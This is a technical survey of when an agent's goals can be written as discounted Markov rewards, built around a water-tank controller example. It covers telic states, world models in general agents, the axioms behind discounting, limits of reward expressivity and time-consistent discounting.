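Finding the best controller of a given size is also difficult. With two actions, two possible observations and ten memory states, there are $(2 \times 10^2)^{10}$, or about $10^{23}$, ways to fill in the controller's table, even if it never chooses at random.

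A planner may need only finitely many responses even when it can hold infinitely many beliefs. If there have been k full hours since the last low one, the valve from the earlier section is sticking with probability k/(k + 1). Suppose an operator wants to reset it by hand as soon as it is at least 80% likely to be sticking. She should do so after four full hours in a row, so she only has to count to four.

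### Grouping experience by what the agent wants

An agent with too little memory for its goal can also use a coarser goal. The neuroscientist Nadav Amir and several co-authors explore this idea in a series of papers. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) start with a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, as Bowling and colleagues do. They then group equally good distributions into a single class, called a *telic state* after the Greek word for purpose.

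Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, illustrate this with six routes to a park. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all six routes belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the others form another.

Each policy produces a distribution over histories, so policies also fall into telic states. A telic state groups policies by how good their results are, whereas a machine's memory state groups past histories.

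In the 2023 paper, Amir and colleagues apply the idea to rats. At the start of each trial, a rat smelled one of three odours. One meant sugar water was available on the left, one on the right, and the third on either side. One side delivered its liquid sooner or in larger amounts than the other, and this difference changed between blocks of trials. They modelled a rat's goal as a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices. For each rat, they chose the weights that gave the highest average score per trial, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

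Compared with simulated animals that chose sides at random, the rats had significantly larger weights for large amounts and short delays, but not for the right side. With the fitted weights, their scores were also significantly higher than the simulated animals' scores (p < 0.0001). This shows that rats prefer more sugar water and less waiting, but it is weak evidence that goals organise how rats represent their experience. The researchers chose the three differences themselves, and the score is linear in the weights, so the fitted weights are just the rat's average differences, scaled to the required size.

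*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) adds two limits on the agent. The first is that it can't notice differences in success probability of ε or less. On objective 5, the two pumping policies (98.8% and 95.2%) are equivalent for an agent with ε = 5% but not for one with ε = 1%. This rule doesn't always divide policies into separate classes. With ε = 5%, a policy that succeeds 94% of the time is equivalent to one at 90% and to one at 98%, but those two aren't equivalent to each other. Fixed cut-offs in success probability avoid this problem, and the paper's simulation uses them.

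The other limit concerns how much the agent can change its policy at once. Amir and colleagues measure a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how surprising the new policy's histories would be to somebody who expected the old policy. A set of telic states is *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach each of them from its default policy in finitely many changes, none with a divergence above a fixed capacity δ:

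$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{new}} \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}) \le \delta.$$

By this measure, an agent can never adopt an action to which its default policy gives zero probability, because a history that was impossible under that policy makes the divergence infinite. A controller whose default policy is "always pump" could therefore never start resting, but it could if the default policy occasionally rested.

If the agent can't reach a telic state, the algorithm adds an intermediate one that it can reach. The algorithm finds the point in the unreachable state closest to the default policy, moves towards it as far as δ allows, and creates a new telic state there, ranked between the original two.

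Amir and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated walk along a line. The agent starts at 0 and takes 30 random steps. Its goal is to end between 1 and 3 and to avoid ending between −3 and −1. By default, its steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It can detect differences above ε = 0.1 and change its policy by at most 1 bit per step. They report that when the centre of the target moves from 2 to 2.5, the target becomes unreachable. Their algorithm then adds an intermediate state around a policy with a mean step of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 1.15, which makes the target reachable again.

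These numbers don't fit the formulas in the paper. Thirty steps with a mean of 1.37 would take the agent to about 41, far past the target. A policy with a mean step of 1/12 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would end in the moved target about 21 percentage points more often than in the region to avoid. That policy would need less than half a bit per step, so the target should have been reachable without a stepping stone. The 2025 paper repeats the simulation without adding an experiment. This example doesn't show that the algorithm is useful, though it may be.

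Amir and colleagues (2025) also suggest that an agent could choose its actions using only the telic state that best explains its history so far. They acknowledge that this loses information and may not be optimal. For objective 1, the lost information can be what the agent needs. The histories F and L are equally good because both are fine so far, but a low tank needs the pump and a full one doesn't. The three-state monitor distinguishes these histories.

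### What an agent needs to know to meet many goals

A policy for a single objective need not contain much knowledge. For example, "always pump" is the best way to limit low hours whether the pump works 90% or 99% of the time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that can pursue many different goals needs to know more.

Their environments have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach state A eventually, then be in state B at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can see which actions the agent would choose for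 each goal can estimate every transition probability P in the environment with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the tank's pump, P is 0.9. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most 10 percentage points at depth 21 and at most 1 percentage point at depth 2,001.

The proof offers the agent a series of bets. For example, the agent can bet that at most k of the next 100 hours of pumping will end with a full tank, or that more than k will, and its first action shows which bet it chose. A perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 90, which reveals that the pump works about 90% of the time.

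This also means that no fixed amount of storage is enough for goals of every depth if the agent has to cope with any pump, however reliable. Each time the depth of its goals quadruples, the error bound halves, so the agent needs about one more bit of information about the pump.

Agents that only pursue goals for the next step don't need such a model. If an agent pumps when asked for a full tank in the next hour, we learn that pumping is at least as likely to work as resting, but we can't bound either probability.

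Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated the training ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's success rate was, on average, within 4% of the best possible.

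The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could choose every bet by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't act at random. An agent can be asked to choose between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. With the tank's pump, a perfect agent would bet on 21 full readings in a row rather than one low reading, but would bet on one low reading rather than 22 full ones. These two choices show that the pump's reliability is between 89.7% and 90.1%.

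The result holds even when the agent can't see the state and so can't tell whether it has met its goal. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to choose the option more likely to succeed at the start. After that, acting at random is as good as anything else, because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delays were penalized. It also fails for goals about observations, because if every state looks the same, an agent can meet all such goals as well as possible without knowing anything about the states.

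## When can an objective be written as a sum of discounted rewards?

Reinforcement learning usually expresses an objective through rewards, which are numbers that the agent receives at each step. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The rewards are normally *Markov*, meaning that each depends only on the latest observation and action, so an agent can calculate them without any memory.

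In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards can express everything people mean by goals. None of the five tank objectives is written as such a sum, so it matters which objectives we can rewrite as one.

### What makes the discount factor constant

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked what a score for endless streams must look like if it meets a few simple conditions. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists them as postulates about a planner's score. For a tank whose hourly water level can take any value from empty to full, they are:

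- *Continuity*: slight changes in the levels change the score only slightly.
- *Sensitivity*: the level in the first hour can affect the score.
- *Non-complementarity*: which first-hour level is better doesn't depend on the later hours, and which later hours are better doesn't depend on the first.
- *Stationarity*: if two streams have the same first hour, removing it from both and moving everything else forward by an hour doesn't change which is better.
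- *Boundedness*: there is a best stream and a worst one.

These conditions allow any fixed formula that combines the value of the first hour with the score of the rest, so the score need not be a sum. To get a sum, we also need the trade-off between the first two hours not to depend on later hours. The score is then a sum of separate hourly terms, $v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots$, where $x_t$ is the level in hour t.

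Stationarity makes the discount factor constant. If we put the same hour in front of every stream, each level moves back by an hour and the streams now rank by $v_2(x_1) + v_3(x_2) + \dots$. This ranking must be the same as before. The two sums can agree on every pair of streams only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, so each hour's term is the same multiple γ of the term before it (apart from constants, which don't affect the ranking). The score is therefore

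$$U(x_1, x_2, \dots) = u(x_1) + \gamma u(x_2) + \gamma^2 u(x_3) + \dots$$

γ must be below 1, because otherwise an equal improvement in every hour would add up to an infinite gain. Koopmans derived impatience from simple conditions of this kind for broad classes of streams. Someone who wants all hours to count equally, as Ramsey did, therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions.

None of the five tank objectives satisfies all of these conditions. Objectives 1 and 5 violate stationarity. Under objective 1, for example, L L F F… fails and L F F F… succeeds, but both succeed once their shared first hour is removed. Objectives 2, 3 and 4 satisfy stationarity but not sensitivity, because the first hour never affects whether they are met.

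People's choices also often violate stationarity. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, after 100 days, would take the $100 rather than wait another day. If this person's preferences about delays are always the same, removing the 100 days that both options share reverses the ranking.

### Choosing between uncertain histories

Koopmans' conditions compare streams whose contents are known in advance. A controller with an unreliable pump has to choose between probability distributions over histories. For this case, Bowling and colleagues start from four axioms by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

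- *Completeness* and *transitivity*, which mean the same for distributions as for streams.
- *Independence*: mixing two distributions A and B with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when each history can be given a score u so that a distribution with a higher average score always ranks higher.

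Independence is the most demanding of the four. Suppose an operator wants to use as little electricity as possible, provided that the expected number of low hours per month is at most 10. She has three plans:

| Plan | Expected low hours | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 |
| B | 12 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 90 |

She prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and C averages 6 low hours and 55 kWh, while one between A and C averages 5 low hours and 70 kWh. Both respect the limit, so she prefers the toss with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that objectives with constraints can violate independence. We could tell the operator to use a fixed penalty for each low hour, but that would replace the limit she asked for.

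If all four axioms hold, a reward exists for every finite history. We can define the reward for an hour t after a history h as the change in score, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These changes add up to the total score. Bowling and colleagues point out that this reward may depend on the entire history. For objective 5, for example, the agent needs the tally of full and low hours to know when to subtract a point. A bounded agent may not be able to calculate the reward.

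### The axiom behind Markov rewards

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. They call a single observation and action a *transition*. Write t·A for the distribution A with transition t placed in front of every history. The axiom requires that for each t, there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that for all A and B,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

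where ∼ means "exactly as good as". If γ(t) is 1, this describes a fair coin toss between A and B, and the axiom says that it doesn't matter which of them the additional hour delays. In general, it says that putting t first multiplies the difference between any two continuations by γ(t):

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Their theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when it comes from a score with u(empty history) = 0 and

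$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where transition t comes first and history h follows. The proof is short. If B is the empty history, the equation above becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A), and we can call u(t) the reward r(t). Conversely, if the score has this form, r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A), which leaves the axiom.

For a history of three transitions, the formula gives

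$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3).$$

The discount factor can depend on what happens, which makes the formula more flexible than one with a constant γ. For example, suppose a full hour has reward 0 and discount factor 1, and a low hour has reward −1 and discount factor 0. Nothing after the first low hour counts, so the total is 0 if the tank is never low and −1 otherwise, which means that the objective "never low" has a Markov reward.

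In 2022, Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed the axiom that putting the same transition in front of two distributions over histories never changes which distribution is better. This is Koopmans's stationarity applied to uncertain histories. Given the theorem's other four axioms, it is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) may be any positive number. It does not guarantee that γ(t) is the same for every transition.

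Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that works out the rewards and discount factors from comparisons. For the tank, it needs only nine histories: the empty one, each of the four possible hours alone, and each of those hours twice in a row. Suppose an operator considers one full hour as good as a 10/19 chance of two full hours and otherwise nothing. Two full hours then score 1.9 times as much as one, so the discount factor after a full hour is 0.9. This calculation fails for an hour with zero reward, because two such hours score zero whatever the discount factor is. In that case, the operator has to compare histories in which a different kind of hour follows the zero-reward one.

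If every discount factor is 1 and every full hour earns a reward of 1, the score is the number of full hours so far. Bowling and colleagues' method then ranks policies like the overtaking rule applied to expected totals, with the same gap, and a policy with a higher long-run average always ranks higher. The method can also rank policies whose averages are equal. "Always pump" and "rest in the first hour, then always pump" both leave the tank low in 10% of hours in the long run, but if the first reading is full, "always pump" stays ahead forever by 0.2 expected full hours.

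### Repairing objective 1

Objective 1, never low two hours running, has no Markov reward if the agent observes only the gauge. Suppose a history scores 1 if it has met the objective so far and 0 if it has failed. The histories "low" and "full" both score 1, so the difference between their scores is 0. If we add a low hour before each, "low, low" scores 0 and "low, full" scores 1, so the difference becomes 1. Temporal γ-indifference requires the new difference to be γ(low) times the old one, which is impossible because the old one is 0.

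The reward for a second low hour has to differ from the reward for a first one, and the gauge reading is the same in both. The three-state monitor from the earlier section can tell them apart. If the observation includes the monitor's state just before each reading, we can use these rewards:

| Monitor's state before the reading | Reward if full | Reward if low |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 |
| Warned | 0 | −1 |
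| Failed | 0 | 0 |

With discount factors of 1, the total is 0 if the objective holds and −1 if it fails, which is the original score minus 1. The agent can run the monitor itself. The same method works for any finite machine that can calculate the score so far. Reward machines, described in the section on temporal logic, build on this method. The method doesn't help with objective 5, which would need an unbounded counter.

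Some sequences of observations are now impossible, which is a small technical complication. For instance, the monitor can't be clear right after a low hour, and an operator may have no opinion about a history in which it is. Bowling and colleagues suggest that one could weaken the axiom to cover only sequences the machine can produce.

The discount factors in the repair also have to be 1. With a constant factor below 1, a late failure would count less than an early one, but under objective 1 they count equally.

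### Discount factors that vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a rational agent need not have a constant discount factor. We can see this with four endless histories and invented scores:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Always full | 100 |
| Always low | 0 |
| One full hour, then always low | 10 |
| One low hour, then always full | 70 |

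These scores seem reasonable, since an early low hour might damage the pipes and make the later supply less useful. But if the discount factor γ is constant and the reward depends only on the reading, a full hour must have reward 100(1 − γ) and a low hour must have reward 0. The third score then requires γ = 0.9, and the fourth requires γ = 0.7. If the discount factor can also depend on the reading, all four scores fit when full hours have reward 10 and factor 0.9, and low hours have reward 0 and factor 0.7.

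Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path and can jump down but not climb up. Pitis assigns a score of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle and 50 to the high, and also scores four routes that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the scores for the high path and the four routes with jumps imply −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle, which reverses their order. No other constant γ below 1 works either.

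Pitis doesn't rank histories. The objects of preference are *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The first four of Pitis's seven axioms are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The other three are specific to planning:

- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions*: two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
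- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent ranks plans for later steps in the same way just before it acts and just after, while the outcome of the action is still unknown.
- *Horizon continuity*: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the score approaches that of never switching as n grows.

Horizon continuity rules out all five tank objectives. Suppose the pump never fails and the tank starts full. A controller that pumps for n hours and then rests forever fails all five with probability 1, however large n is, while a controller that always pumps meets them all. The score would therefore be 0 for every n and jump to 1 in the limit. The axiom also fails for Hutter's agent, which can always collect more by waiting but gets nothing if it waits forever.

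Pitis uses the seven axioms to derive a formula like that of Bowling and colleagues, with a reward and a discount factor for each state and action. The factor can exceed 1, as long as the weights shrink in the long run. Suppose the factor is 1.2 for hours when the tank is low and 0.8 for hours when it is full, and the tank always refills after one low hour. Every two consecutive hours then multiply the weight on later rewards by at most 0.96, so the weights shrink toward zero. Earlier economists had ruled out factors above 1 by imagining the same step repeated forever. Pitis replies that an agent needn't have preferences about impossible sequences, just as a chess program needn't evaluate a game that repeats the same pawn move every turn.

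The axioms assume that preferences don't depend on the past. When they do depend on it, Pitis groups histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences between future policies, and treats each group as a new state. This resembles the grouping in the Myhill–Nerode theorem and, like that grouping, can produce infinitely many states.

The best policy alone can't show whether a constant γ is adequate. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy its correct score and also gives the correct score to any single departure from it. For the four histories above, suppose the controller can choose each reading. With γ = 0.9, the required rewards are 10 for a full hour and −20 for a low one. "Always full" then scores 100 and "one low hour, then always full" scores 70, as they should. But other histories come out in the wrong order:

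| History | Correct score | Score with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full and low alternating forever, starting full | 27.0 | −42.1 |
| Four low hours, then always full | 24.0 | −3.2 |

An agent that finds the optimal policy won't be affected, but one that has to settle for something worse may choose badly.

This approach has a practical weakness because it relies on preferences between prospects that start in different states, and nobody ever chooses between those. Pitis imagines the designer choosing from behind a veil of ignorance and admits that such preferences are hard to measure. Research on varying discount factors continues nonetheless, for example in *AdaGamma* (2026), on state-dependent discounting. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) extends the axiomatic approach to entropy-regularized policies, which favour better actions but keep some randomness.

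### Tasks defined by acceptable behaviour

A designer may prefer to say which behaviour is acceptable and look for a reward that produces it. If she wants one particular policy, with one fixed action per state, this is easy, because she can give a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three more general kinds of task:

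- A *set of acceptable policies*, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse.
- An *order on policies*, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An *order on trajectories*, which are histories of a fixed length.

They assume a known Markov decision process with finitely many states, a fixed discount factor γ and deterministic policies. For each kind of task, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function.

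Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose a controller works alternating day and night shifts, and the operator wants it to pump in exactly one of them but doesn't mind which. Let a be the total discounted reward that the controller gains by pumping during the day instead of resting, and let b be the gain from pumping at night. Relative to never pumping, the four policies score as follows:

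| Policy | Score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump by day only | a | yes |
| Pump at night only | b | yes |
| Always pump | a + b | no |
| Never pump | 0 | no |

b must be negative for "pump by day only" to beat "always pump", but positive for "pump at night only" to beat "never pump", so no reward can satisfy both conditions. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task in which a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

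Adding memory to the state solves this problem too. If the state at night records what the controller did during the day, the reward can be 1 for doing the opposite and 0 otherwise.

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. For each policy, the algorithms calculate how often the agent will take each action in each state, with later uses discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by an unknown reward, so every requirement of the task is a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming can then solve for the rewards in polynomial time.

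For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. Comparing neighbours is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, leads from any policy to an optimal one. If the series starts at an unacceptable policy and ends at an acceptable one, it must pass through a neighbour, and every acceptable policy is better than all the neighbours. If the rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding rewards that produce a given order on policies becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm.

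In their first experiment, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and tested whether a reward existed for each set. The standard environment had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and they varied six features, such as the number of states and the size of the sets. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward. More sets had a reward when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest and didn't have to be equally good, and fewer did when the acceptable policies were very different from each other.

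A simple argument explains much of this. If two policies are both optimal and the agent can reach every state, then any policy that follows one or the other in each state is also optimal. Two policies can therefore be the only optimal ones only if they differ in a single state. With 81 policies, each policy differs in a single state from 8 of the other 80, which leaves one pair in ten. But nobody would want a random pair of policies as a task, so we can't tell from the experiment how often real tasks can't be expressed with a reward.

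The second experiment used a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were both very cautious: next to the fire, the agent chose a safe direction and waited for a slip to move it along. Over 50 runs of 250 ten-step episodes, a standard learning algorithm quickly matched one of these policies when trained on the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly further from an acceptable policy. This shows that the method works, but the difference isn't surprising, because the designed reward already encoded which policies were acceptable.

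Bowling and colleagues object to defining tasks by policies. They hold that a goal comes before any particular environment, and that an intelligent agent's job is to work out which behaviour achieves it. If the task is already a list of acceptable policies, the agent only has to carry one out, and the designer must know the environment to write the list.

A result by Abel and colleagues supports this objection. They describe a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments, but no single reward that works in both. The actions have opposite effects in the two environments, so the same policy keeps the agent in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second. (Their proof allows rewards to depend only on the state. In this example, a reward for the prescribed actions themselves would work in both.)

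However, the objection doesn't rule out the day-and-night task, because the operator can also state it as an order on trajectories. The task violates temporal γ-indifference, which doesn't allow the first shift to reverse the ranking of what follows. In this task, resting at night is better after a day of pumping and worse after a day of rest.

### Several rewards and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because in complex environments a learning algorithm rarely finds the best one. They first consider agents with several rewards, such as one for full hours and one for saving electricity. A designer could combine these in many ways:

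- Maximise full hours, and use electricity only to break ties.
- Judge each policy by whichever of its two totals is worse.
- Set a target for each total and count how many targets the policy meets.
- Reach a target for full hours first, then save as much electricity as possible.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several only if the combined objective ranks policies by a weighted sum of the separate totals. None of the four rules above does this, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets every target.

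For example, suppose one pump serves two tanks, and the objective is to maximize the score of the tank with the lower score. One policy earns 10 points for the first tank and 0 for the second, another does the reverse, and a third shares the pump and earns 5 for each. Sharing is best under this objective. But under any weighted sum of the two tanks' scores, the sharing policy's total is halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

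A designer may also want an agent to avoid risk. In an example by Skalse and Abate, one policy always earns 5 points and another earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5 points, but many people would choose the sure 5. Economists model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The sure option then has a value of 2.24, and the gamble has an average value of 1.66.

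Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no new hourly rewards can have a discounted sum equal to the square root of the old one. This is because if two Markov rewards rank all endless histories alike, one discounted sum equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Any new reward that keeps the old ranking therefore leads to the same attitude to risk.

The theorem needs a lower limit on γ, which the paper leaves as an open question. Suppose γ is 0.1 and three kinds of hour have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. All later hours together can add at most about 0.11, so the first hour in which two histories differ decides which is better. If we lower the middle reward to 0.4, every comparison between histories stays the same, but the new total is not a rescaled version of the old one. This rarely matters in practice because designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

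The theorem also covers histories that can't occur in a given environment. If the agent can never return to a state it has left, a designer who knows the environment may be able to choose rewards that produce the desired aversion to risk. Those rewards would generally stop working in a different environment.

As before, the agent can use memory to get around the limit. If its state includes the total so far, the reward can depend on how much the next hour changes the square root. But with γ = 0.9 and hourly rewards of 0 or 1, the number of possible totals doubles every hour, so an agent with finite memory can track the total only approximately. Other researchers change the learning method instead of the reward. For example, *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines risk-sensitive learning with more general forms of discounting.

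### Tasks about what is possible

Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal tasks*, which concern what an agent could do and not only what it does. In their example, the agent must always be able to return to its starting state. It never has to go back, so you can't tell from its history alone whether it has obeyed. A tank operator might require the controller to always be able to refill the tank within two hours, even if it never has to do so.

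In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task. An engineer who knows the pump can list the conditions from which a refill would take too long and penalise each of them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the task depends on the environment only trivially. With a weaker pump, for example, the engineer would need a longer list.

They consider this a serious limitation, because reinforcement learning is meant to let agents pursue tasks in environments that nobody has fully described. An agent could estimate the pump's reliability from experience and update the list itself, but its reward would then depend on everything it had learned about the pump, not just on the latest reading and action.

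## How much weight does discounting leave on the far future?

A discounted sum gives some weight to every future step, but the weights shrink quickly. With a constant discount factor γ, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on. The weights from step T onward are the same series multiplied by $\gamma^T$, so their share of the total is

$$\frac{\gamma^T+\gamma^{T+1}+\gamma^{T+2}+\dots}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots}=\gamma^T.$$

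At γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the weight remains after 459 steps, or about 19 days for a controller that acts once an hour. Hutter defines the *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which half the weight remains, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). This is about 14 steps at γ = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

Computer arithmetic also limits how far ahead rewards can count. Suppose a program adds up discounted rewards one by one and the sum is near 100. Adding less than about $7 \times 10^{-15}$ to a standard 64-bit number of that size doesn't change it. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth less than that after roughly 3,200 steps, or four and a half months if each step is an hour. After about 3,700 steps, even all the remaining rewards together are too small to change the sum.

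### A tank that recovers too late

Objective 3 requires the tank to be always full from some hour on. Suppose a controller can choose between two behaviours. Under A, the tank is full for 100 hours and then low forever. Under B, it is low for 100 hours and then full forever. Only B meets the objective. But if a full hour earns 1 and a low hour earns 0, the scores at γ = 0.99 are

$$A=\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99}\approx 63.4, \qquad B=\frac{0.99^{100}}{1-0.99}\approx 36.6.$$

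Choosing other rewards for the two readings doesn't help. As long as a full hour earns more than a low one, the score is a positive multiple of the discounted number of full hours, plus a constant, so A still scores higher.

B wins if $\gamma^{100}$ is above 1/2, which requires γ to be above about 0.9931. Raising γ to 0.999 meets this condition, but A wins again if the first stretch lasts 693 hours. At γ = 0.999999, A wins if it lasts about 79 years. For every γ below 1, a long enough first stretch brings the error back, because it determines almost all of the discounted score but, being finite, has no effect on objective 3.

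Objective 3 may not always be the better guide. An owner who needs water only for the next four days would reasonably prefer A.

### Which weights lead to consistent plans?

An agent is *time-consistent* if it still wants to carry out its earlier plans when the time comes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents that may weigh the future differently at each step. At step k, the agent gives weight $d_t^k$ to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when its weights at each later step are a rescaled copy of its original weights:

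$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t\ge k.$$

Rescaling all the weights doesn't change which plan is best, so this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. If the agent is exactly indifferent at step 1 between rewards at two future times, and its weights for those times later have a different ratio, it will no longer be indifferent. A small change to one of the rewards can then make its later choice contradict its plan.

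Most discounting schemes use *sliding* weights, which depend only on the delay, so tomorrow's weights are today's weights shifted by one step. Time consistency also requires tomorrow's weights to be a rescaled copy of today's, so each weight must be the same multiple of the one before. Discounting by a constant γ is therefore the only time-consistent sliding scheme, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. The argument is similar to the one from stationarity in the previous section.

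*Hyperbolic* weights, which economists use to model human impatience, fail the test. If the weight after a delay of n steps is 1/(1 + n), a reward of 1 received immediately is worth more than a reward of 1.5 at the next step, which is worth 0.75. If both rewards are delayed by another 50 steps, the preference reverses, because the larger reward is then worth 0.029 and the smaller one 0.020.

Other schemes are also consistent if they attach weights to fixed dates instead of delays. Hutter discusses giving step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The total weight from step k onward is then 1/k, which falls by half at step 2k, so the agent's effective horizon always equals its age. This avoids choosing a time scale, and Hutter remarks that people also seem to plan about as many years ahead as they have lived.

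But half of the weight falls on the first step, and at the outset behaviour A scores 0.990 to B's 0.010. The scheme leaves more weight on the remaining future than γ = 0.99 does only after about 650 steps. The agent also needs an unbounded clock, since its best action can depend on its age. A constant γ requires no clock because the relative weights of future steps are the same at every step. Later work on general discounting doesn't always cover schemes that decay this slowly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, extends its results only to sequences that decay faster than a geometric one.

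An agent may also know that its weights are inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter suggest treating such an agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Take the agent from the first section that looks two steps ahead and never collects its growing payment. It should wait if it expects to collect at the next step. Otherwise it should collect now, because any later payment is beyond its horizon. This gives two stable plans, collecting at odd steps or collecting at even steps, and the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

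Small inconsistencies in an agent's discount weights are mostly harmless. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the resulting loss, measured by the agent's original weights, is at most about the sum of the changes in its weights from step to step. Rounding errors in a constant γ can't produce behaviour like endless waiting.

### Two discount factors in one agent

Suppose that an agent serves two owners with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, and gives their scores equal weight. It can take a prize of 1.00 or wait one step for a prize of 1.04:

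| | Value of the 1.00 prize | Value of the 1.04 prize |
|---|---|---|
| First prize available now | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| First prize 50 steps ahead | 0.305 | 0.314 |

From 50 steps away, the agent plans to wait for the larger prize, because the impatient owner hardly cares about either. Once the smaller prize is eight steps away, the impatient owner's preference prevails and the agent switches to the smaller prize.

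Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which such changes of mind are ruinous. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds the two scores:

| Plan | Total score |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
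| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever and ends up with the worst of the four.

Pitis proves that no other way of combining the scores avoids the problem. The proof assumes that both owners and the combined agent are time-consistent and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the agent is indifferent whenever both owners are, and that each owner has some influence. A theorem of John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's score must be a weighted sum of the owners' scores, with fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$.

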